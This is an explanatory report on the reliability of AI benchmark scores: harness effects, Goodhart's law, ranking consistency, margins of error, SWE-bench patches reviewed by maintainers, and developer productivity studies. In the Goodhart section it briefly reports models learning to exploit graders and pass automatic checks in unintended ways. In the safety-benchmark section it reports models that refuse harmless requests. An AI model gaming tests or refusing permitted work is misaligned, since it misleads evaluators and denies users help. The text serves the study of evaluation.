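The harness determines what instructions and tools a model has and how much of its earlier work it can see. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness could move GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available model, by up to 15. One reason is that models don't handle all tools equally well. In Brand and Denain's tests, some models often failed to use the tools at all, and each such attempt counted as a failure.

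The harness matters less on simpler tests. Epoch ran one of OpenAI's openly available models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, with different instructions and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could produce with so few questions. The company that hosts an openly available model can matter more, because some hosts returned errors or cut answers short.

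A much larger effect appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. (It is unrelated to the ARC school science questions.) The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 results for OpenAI's model under two harnesses and six settings for how much it reasons:

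| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses the record when it grows too long. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

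OpenAI had seen the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with these two features on. Without them, the model had to work out each game again after every move, and in long games it could no longer see its oldest moves.

Comparisons between models are misleading if the harness changes too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 55 points instead of 92.

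Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI uses those features in ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, so the higher score is more relevant to people who use those products. It would be less relevant to a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning. If someone tunes a harness to a particular benchmark, however, its advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

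### Goodhart's law

People often explain misleading scores with Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control. For example, models with higher scores may generally be better, but that pattern can weaken once developers choose or train models to get higher scores.

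The law explains selective reporting well, since a developer has no reason to pick the luckiest of 27 results unless it cares about its ranking. It probably also explains much of grader exploitation, though METR's results don't establish the cause. If training rewards a model for passing automatic checks, the model can learn to pass them in any way that works, including ways nobody intended.

Goodhart's law only partly explains contamination. A developer may train on test-like problems to raise a score, and Zhang and colleagues suspected this of several little-known models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard but did much worse on GSM1k. But test items can also enter the training data by accident. The law isn't needed to explain faulty items. The errors in FrontierMath were mistakes by the people who made it, and these lowered models' scores. Most harness effects don't fit the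 law either, unless someone tunes the harness to the test.

To measure the effect of training for a particular ranking, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely follows the Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

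## When do benchmarks rank models correctly?

When Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems in FrontierMath, the models' scores rose but their order stayed similar. Image-recognition benchmarks have shown the same pattern for years, with a model's score often changing a lot from one test to another while its rank changes little. Language models are harder to rank, partly because training prepares some of them much better than others for a given test. Different benchmarks still rank them in a fairly similar order when the models differ widely in quality, but are a poor guide to which of several close rivals is best.

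### Hardt's argument

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the usual complaints: researchers exploit flaws in the data, competition invites gaming, and results often don't carry over to the real world. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts all of them but points out that benchmarks guided a decade of real progress in image recognition. He thinks this worked because they ranked models correctly. Accuracy levels don't carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings usually do, so he regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

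Much of his evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 classes. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers gathered new test photographs in much the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. The researchers also selected an easier set of new photographs, on which the leading models lost at most one point. The twelve best models each moved by at most one place in the ranking on this set, a rank correlation of 0.97.

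These results leave room for doubt, because the models had learned from ImageNet's photographs, and the new photographs came from the same website and had the same classes. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size. Its 1,000 classes are different from ImageNet's. A program chose the images from the web by comparing their captions with definitions of the classes, and nobody checked the labels. The researchers then trained nine well-known model designs on the dataset from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each.

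The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as the worst on both. The probability of nine models falling into a given order by chance is 1 in 362,880. However, Salaudeen and Hardt chose landmark designs from across a decade, and large differences in quality are the easiest to reproduce. They also discuss earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which rankings on some smaller and older image datasets matched ImageNet's less closely, although the correlation was still strong.

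### Which flaws change the order?

ImageNet ranked models well despite its flaws. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label. A little algebra shows how a ranking can survive this. Suppose that a share *q* of the items is flawed, and that a model gets a share *a* of the sound items and a share *c* of the flawed ones right. Its score is

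(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *c*.

If *c* is the same for every model, the flaw shrinks every gap between models but can't reverse any of them. If 20% of the items are flawed, a 10-point lead on the sound items becomes an 8-point lead overall.

Flawed items change the order of two models only if the weaker model outscores the stronger one by enough on those items. Suppose model A gets 70% of the sound items right and model B gets 66%. If 20% of all items are flawed, B overtakes A when it leads by more than 16 points on the flawed ones (0.8 × 4 / 0.2). This could happen if B has memorised their answers or has learned a shortcut that A hasn't, as some systems did in the 2018 argument contest.

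### Why language models are harder to rank

Researchers who competed on ImageNet trained their models on the same photographs, but developers of language models choose their own training text, and outsiders seldom know what is in it. One model may have been trained on thousands of questions like those in the test, while a better model has seen few. Hardt compares the first model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. Such training differs from contamination because the test items themselves need not have been in the training text.

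Combining many tests into one ranking causes another problem. Hardt writes that adding weak models to popular collections of benchmarks can change the order of the leaders. In this invented example, a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tests:

| Model | Places with A and B only | Average | Places after C and D join | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 |
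| B | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| C | – | – | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| D | – | – | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |

Adding models C and D moves the lead from A to B, although A's and B's answers haven't changed. C and D both beat A on the third test, where A drops to fourth place. Averaging scores instead of places would prevent this, but tests with widely varying scores would then count for more than tests with similar scores.

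### The same training before every test

One possible remedy for the cramming problem is to train every model equally for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, first tested 61 openly available models, as released, on 24 benchmarks. They then used the same procedure to fine-tune each model on each benchmark's training items, and tested it again.

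They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the two benchmarks therefore put a share (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs in the same order.

| Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
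| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |

On average, two benchmarks ranked 76% of the pairs of models the same way before the training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The low figure for mathematics in the middle column shows buyers that choosing a test on the right subject doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking.

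To check whether the fine-tuning itself had created the agreement, Zhang and colleagues measured, before fine-tuning, how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have seen. They then compared the results with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For models not yet trained to follow instructions, τ averaged 0.78, so the later rankings seem to reflect differences in quality that already existed. For instruction-trained models it was only 0.51, which the researchers had expected because learning to follow instructions makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

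The result is convincing for these models, but they ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and ranking such a mixed group is much easier than ranking leading models of similar quality. The method also requires fine-tuning the models on training items. Many newer benchmarks lack such items, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

Ranking models after equal training shows which would be best after further training, which a company needs to know if it plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents. A company that will use a model as delivered should look at the ranking before that training, because the company will benefit from any preparation the model has already had, provided that its work resembles the tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also suggest that rankings after equal training will carry over to users' own tasks,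 but they tested this only between benchmarks.

### The general factor

If benchmarks on medicine, grammar and arithmetic rank models in much the same order, a single underlying quality may explain most of the differences between them. More than a century ago, psychologists similarly noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They called the shared dimension a general factor.

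A simple way to measure how much benchmarks have in common is to compute the first principal component, the weighted sum of their scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. For 12 benchmarks, it would capture about 8% of the variation if they had nothing in common and all of it if they were interchangeable. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it captured 70% for the models as released and 86% after equal training, so some of the apparent variety in what models are good at probably came from unequal preparation.

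In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for a general factor in much newer models, using 12 benchmarks whose scores the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Four are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks in which an agent uses tools over many steps. One of these four is GDPval, which consists of tasks from many occupations. Complete scores existed for 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons.

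All 12 benchmarks were positively correlated with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation. The second figure adds little to the first, because if every pair correlated at exactly 0.79, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12 ≈ 81%.

Zhu then tested whether the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. He used a standard rule that accepts another factor only if it is stronger than nearly all those found in random data of the same size. No second factor passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate ability. With only 96 configurations, though, the rule would miss a weak factor.

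Zhu got a different answer from a prediction test, which hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but too consistent to attribute to chance. It appeared with the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

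The improvement also doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, because three factors predicted the eight other benchmarks better as well. Each prediction of an economic benchmark could also draw on the other three, so the result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would have done. Zhu acknowledges that he did not test this. In practice, one overall score captures most of the information the 12 benchmarks provide about a model, and the separate scores add a little.

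These results don't establish that the general factor is usefulness, because they only relate benchmark scores to each other. Zhu measured no outcome outside the leaderboard. Models could differ mainly in an ability that helps with all kinds of work, or partly in an ability to do well on tests.

The general factor also rises with release date, which accounts for about half of its variation. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from ranking newer models above older ones. This rarely helps a buyer, who is usually choosing between models released around the same time.

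Agreement can be much weaker within such a group. Suppose that each score is the sum of general ability and an unrelated part specific to the test. With a correlation of 0.79, ability accounts for 79% of the variance and the specific part for 21%. If the candidates' abilities are only half as spread out, the variance due to ability shrinks to a quarter, and the correlation falls to

(0.79 / 4) / (0.79 / 4 + 0.21) ≈ 0.48.

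The tests are as good as before, but they now agree far less often about which model is better. When Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date from his data, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true change could have been zero.

### Do repaired benchmarks rank models better?

If a flaw affects all models about equally, repairing it should raise or lower their scores without changing their order. Gevers and Daelemans tested this with repaired versions of their four common-sense benchmarks. Researchers had made these by removing faulty items, as in GoldenSwag, or rewording them. Gevers and Daelemans had helped make one of the four.

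Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the 23 models in mostly the same order as the originals. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. None of the repairs consistently improved predictions of performance on the eight related tasks. WinoWhat was much worse than WinoGrande at predicting one of them, a test of false beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.88. A cleaner test is still better evidence that a model has an ability, but it may not help a buyer who only wants to rank models.

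The benchmarks best predicted performance on tasks about false beliefs and the plausibility of a sequence of physical events, but even these results give only limited support to the idea that the benchmarks measure common sense. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation between benchmark scores and performance on any task was clearly different from zero, though with 23 models they could easily have missed a real relationship. On some tasks that depend on what a speaker implies, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse.

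The benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing a model. A model's rank on a common-sense benchmark differed from its rank on a related task by six places on average. If the 23 models were ranked at random, the average difference would be (23² − 1) / (3 × 23) ≈ 7.7 places, so the benchmarks did only slightly better than chance by this measure. The top three models on a benchmark seldom included more than one of the top three on a task.

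Some of this disagreement must be noise, because some tasks have as few as 31 items, too few for even a perfect benchmark to predict scores reliably. The models come from older families such as OPT, Pythia and Llama 3, and the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to fixed answers instead of having them write their own. The study is good evidence that buyers can't tell from a benchmark's name which tasks its ranking will fit, but weaker evidence about how well today's leading models can be ranked.

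### What do 56 benchmarks have in common?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of ability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's makers say it measures. If those labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than either does with a knowledge benchmark.

Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as closely as benchmarks within each group did, although summarisation benchmarks were more distinct. A strong general factor would produce this pattern, and they did not remove its influence. Rankings by ability therefore tend to be consistent, but a buyer can't conclude from a high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark that reasoning is the model's particular strength.

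Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when their makers claimed to measure the same thing. Some seem to measure ability instead of safety. In BBQ, a test of social bias, one item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

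Two groups of safety benchmarks ranked models in nearly opposite orders. Models that more often refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Both rankings can be correct, and averaging them would hide this trade-off, which matters to anyone who needs harmless requests answered.

The way a benchmark is scored affects rankings too. Desai and colleagues studied why some pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks agree more than others. Sharing an answer format and type of grader affected agreement about twice as much as sharing a subject. Benchmarks on which another model grades free answers formed a separate group. They may test something that multiple-choice questions miss, or the grading models may be biased towards certain models, and the correlations can't separate the two explanations. Either way, someone who needs a model to write reports has reason to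 distrust a ranking based on multiple-choice questions.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that benchmarks presented as tests of intelligence fail to predict which models are better in practice. The paper plots scores on two sets of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, beside scores from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Users did not always prefer the models with higher puzzle scores. The same models also did not lead on tests of programming, question answering and extracting names from text.

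Their position paper supports this general claim with only two charts, which is thin evidence, and users' votes and question-answering tests are imperfect measures of practical value. The finding is also compatible with Zhu's. Even if the average correlation between 12 benchmarks is 0.79, a thirteenth could rank models quite differently, and the makers of abstract puzzles design them to test something that other benchmarks don't.

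### How large does a gap have to be?

Two models of equal quality will rarely get exactly the same score, because one of them will be luckier with the items. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and its best published scores reached about 80%. At that score, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way.

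The margin for one score isn't the right measure for comparing two models on the same items, however. Many items are easy enough for both models or too hard for both, and these say nothing about which is better. Only the items that exactly one of them gets right matter. If *d* is their share and *g* is the gap between the two scores, the margin for the gap is

1.96 × √((*d* − *g*²) / *n*).

Suppose two models differ on 10% of 500 items and their scores are 2 points apart. One model is right on 30 of those 50 items and the other on the remaining 20. The margin of error is 2.8 points, so the true difference could lie anywhere from 0.8 points in favour of the lower-scoring model to 4.8 points in favour of the higher-scoring one. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five. So the test doesn't show which model is better. It would need about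 960 items to do so if the gap and the share of differing items stayed the same.

A 4-point gap would be large enough to rank the two models here, even though their separate margins of 3.5 points would overlap. If the models had answered different sets of 500 items, the margin for the gap would have been 5 points, and a 4-point gap would have been too small. Comparing models item by item is therefore more sensitive than comparing two totals, but it requires the results for each item, which a published percentage doesn't provide.

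### Conditions for trusting a ranking

A benchmark can rank models correctly only if they ran with the same harness, or with harnesses that suit each of them equally well. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project that showed models some solved examples first. The rank correlation averaged only 0.25 on four benchmarks where a program checked the exact wording of free answers, and 0.74 on ten others. They suspect that models without solved examples often gave answers in a form the program could not recognise. Only three models appeared in both projects, so the comparison illustrates the problem but can't measure it.

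The items must also be hard enough for the models' scores to differ. Zhu cites a review of sixty benchmarks in which nearly half were saturated, meaning the leading models' scores were too close to tell apart. Suppose one model gets 99% of 500 items right and another gets 98%. If they never fail on the same item, the margin of error on that 1-point gap is 1.5 points, so the test can't show which model is better. Yet the second model made 10 errors and the first made 5, and if that difference were real, it would matter to someone who has to find and correct the errors.

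A benchmark ranks models correctly only if contamination is absent or about equal for all of them. On a single benchmark, a few memorised answers can decide which of two models with similar scores comes first. Contamination matters less in a ranking that combines many benchmarks, since a model is unlikely to have seen the answers to all of them. Zhu reports that in one such ranking from his own work, removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the order of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

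A benchmark can reliably rank two models only if the gap between their scores is larger than the noise. Many gaps near the top of a leaderboard are probably too small. Treating those models as tied is more accurate than trusting their order, and a buyer can then choose among them by price or speed.

Finally, the test has to require similar skills to the job and a similar form of answer. This matters less when one candidate is far better than the others, because the general factor means that such a model will probably lead on most tasks. It becomes decisive when the candidates are close, and a benchmark's name is not enough to show that it tests the right skills. In Gevers and Daelemans' study, for example, benchmarks of social common sense did not reliably predict how well models from a new family would detect sarcasm, although a company that wanted to detect it in customer reviews might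 reasonably have looked at them.

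## Do higher coding scores mean more useful software work?

Coding models have become more useful as their scores have risen, but the scores overstate how much finished work the models deliver. When METR asked maintainers of three software projects to review AI-written changes, the maintainers rejected roughly half of those that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Developers who use AI tools also write far more code than before but release only moderately more software.

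### What a SWE-bench task asks and what its tests check

For each task, the model must write a patch, a set of edits that fixes a known problem in a public software project. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. The people who screened the tasks estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. The benchmark therefore barely tests whether a model can design new features or work out what a vague request means.

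The grader runs two groups of tests on the patched code. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before the patch and should still pass. They are there to catch patches that break something else.

Suppose a calendar program wrongly rejects 29 February 2024. The fail-to-pass test checks that the patched program accepts this date, and a pass-to-pass test checks that it still rejects 31 April. A patch that accepts 29 February in every year passes both tests, although it is wrong for 2023. A correct patch also passes if it copies forty lines of code from elsewhere in the project instead of reusing them, although the copying makes the program harder to maintain.

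The pass-to-pass tests also cover only part of each project, because they come from the test files that the human fix changed. Brand and Denain cite research in which some AI-written patches passed these tests but failed others in the project's full test suite.

### Would the projects accept the changes?

In a public software project, a developer submits a proposed change as a "pull request". A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and either asks for improvements or merges it into the main code. For its study of March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Nobody from Django took part, although it supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks.

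The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a check of 27 tasks, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit found many more overly strict tests, but it covered tasks that a model often failed.

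The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which had previously been merged. Reviewers differ in taste, and these reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this correction, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points before it.

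These two gaps imply the averages behind them. If *a* is the average automated score and *m* the uncorrected merge rate, then

*a* − *m* = 34.9 and *a* − *m* / 0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *a* ≈ 58 and *m* ≈ 23. The models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and the maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes. By these averages, the share is about 42% with the correction and 61% without it.

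Some correction is clearly right, since it would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that merged human work fails a third of the time. But the human pass rate of 68% comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%, so the automated score is too high in either case.

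### Why maintainers rejected passing changes

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejected changes did not solve the problem. Those changes are no use to anyone, but clumsy code that works may be good enough for a script that someone runs once.

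The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its attempts fell short only on quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. GPT-5 wrote code of clearly lower quality than the newer Claude models.

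Each model had one attempt and, unlike most human developers, could not respond to the review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would remove many of the quality problems. A second attempt would surely raise the merge rate, but somebody would have to read the first one and explain what is wrong with it, and that time reduces the model's usefulness. The review was also more lenient than usual in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which the projects normally require.

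### Did the gap change from model to model?

METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time.

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
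| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. The individual figures are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them, but GPT-5's drop fits the maintainers' comments on the quality of its code.

The trend over time is less certain. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the corrected merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could easily be chance. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, which leaves out GPT-5. On scikit-learn's tasks, the merge rate rose faster than the score.

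Merge rates did improve, though. Without the correction, the two trends differ by 15.5 points a year, and the same algebra as before implies that the automated score rose by about 28 points a year and the corrected merge rate by about 18. Most of the benchmark progress therefore also appeared in the maintainers' decisions.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. According to The Decoder, METR researcher Joel Becker said that even tenfold gaps close fast when AI capabilities double every three to six months. That may well be true of later models, but it is a forecast that the study did not test.

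### Do developers finish sooner?

An acceptable change is useful only if getting it from a model takes less time than writing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large, mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They chose the tasks before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools on each one, so they could not pick easier tasks to do with AI.

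The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, at a time when leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Evidently, a model could score this well and still slow developers down. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to other settings, since these developers knew their code unusually well and their projects had very high standards.

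That result is out of date because developers now use much stronger tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

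The later figures suggest a gain, but neither rules out that AI made no difference. METR considers them unreliable because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

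Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference on one and cuts the other to 20 minutes, so it saves her 40 minutes out of 120, or a third. If she submits only the task on which AI makes no difference to the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low. That seems right, although some developers also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

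AI can also save a lot of time on a task without adding as much value. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but increasing the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the developers in the first trial overestimated their own gains by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller increases in value than any other group.

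### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025, before the announcement, and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

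This ratio includes everything that changed at the company in that time. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. Only about 12% came immediately, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect remains uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random, and productive developers may use AI more. Other methods put the average effect between 14% and 42%.

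The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues accept that these checks don't establish how much the added code was worth. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it set no limits on spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

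The gain was 44% in repositories started since 2022, but only 12%, and not clearly different from zero, in older ones. METR's first trial also used mature projects, as does SWE-bench Verified. A high score on that benchmark doesn't mean that developers will gain much when working on such projects.

The extra output strained reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 analysis of public projects run by AI developers and other organisations, found a smaller difference. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests,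 and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI use. This difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but many defects don't lead to a reversal, particularly those that develop slowly. In public projects, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that merged changes from AI agents had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix, compared with human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would.

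Merged changes don't always work as promised, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software run faster. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

### Why gains shrink on the way to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most public projects keep their code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

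| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

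Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that each stage adds. Someone has to review code before merging it, and decide what belongs in a release. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while the human work at the next stage stays the same, their model says that the next stage's output grows by the factor

(θ × *A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human work. Their results fit a σ of 0.25 (ρ = −3), which means the two are poor substitutes. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%, because reviewers become the bottleneck.

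The fit doesn't prove that human bottlenecks are the cause. The formula holds human work fixed, but real developers can use the time they save to review code. Some of the shrinkage may also come from what the researchers counted. AI can inflate line counts by writing long-winded code, and a release may contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss.

### How much of this is the benchmark's fault?

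The benchmark is at fault when its tests accept a patch that doesn't solve the problem or that breaks other code. Better tests would catch many such patches. The benchmark is also partly at fault for ignoring code quality, which maintainers care about, although a benchmark meant only to measure whether a bug is fixed can reasonably leave out style.

The losses after that point have little to do with the tests. A model that fully deserved a perfect score could still produce more changes than a company's reviewers can read, or help build apps that nobody wants. Those outcomes depend on the organisation and its customers, so no test of a model alone can measure them. The mistake here is to read the score as a forecast of productivity.

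### The case for the scores

One argument for trusting the scores more is that usefulness has risen along with them. Maintainers would merge more of the changes written by newer models than by older ones. The developers who returned for METR's second trial had been measured as slower with AI in the first, but were probably faster with it in the second. Demirer and colleagues found that each generation of tools added to the effect of the previous one, and that the effects followed the timing of major model releases. In METR's survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026.

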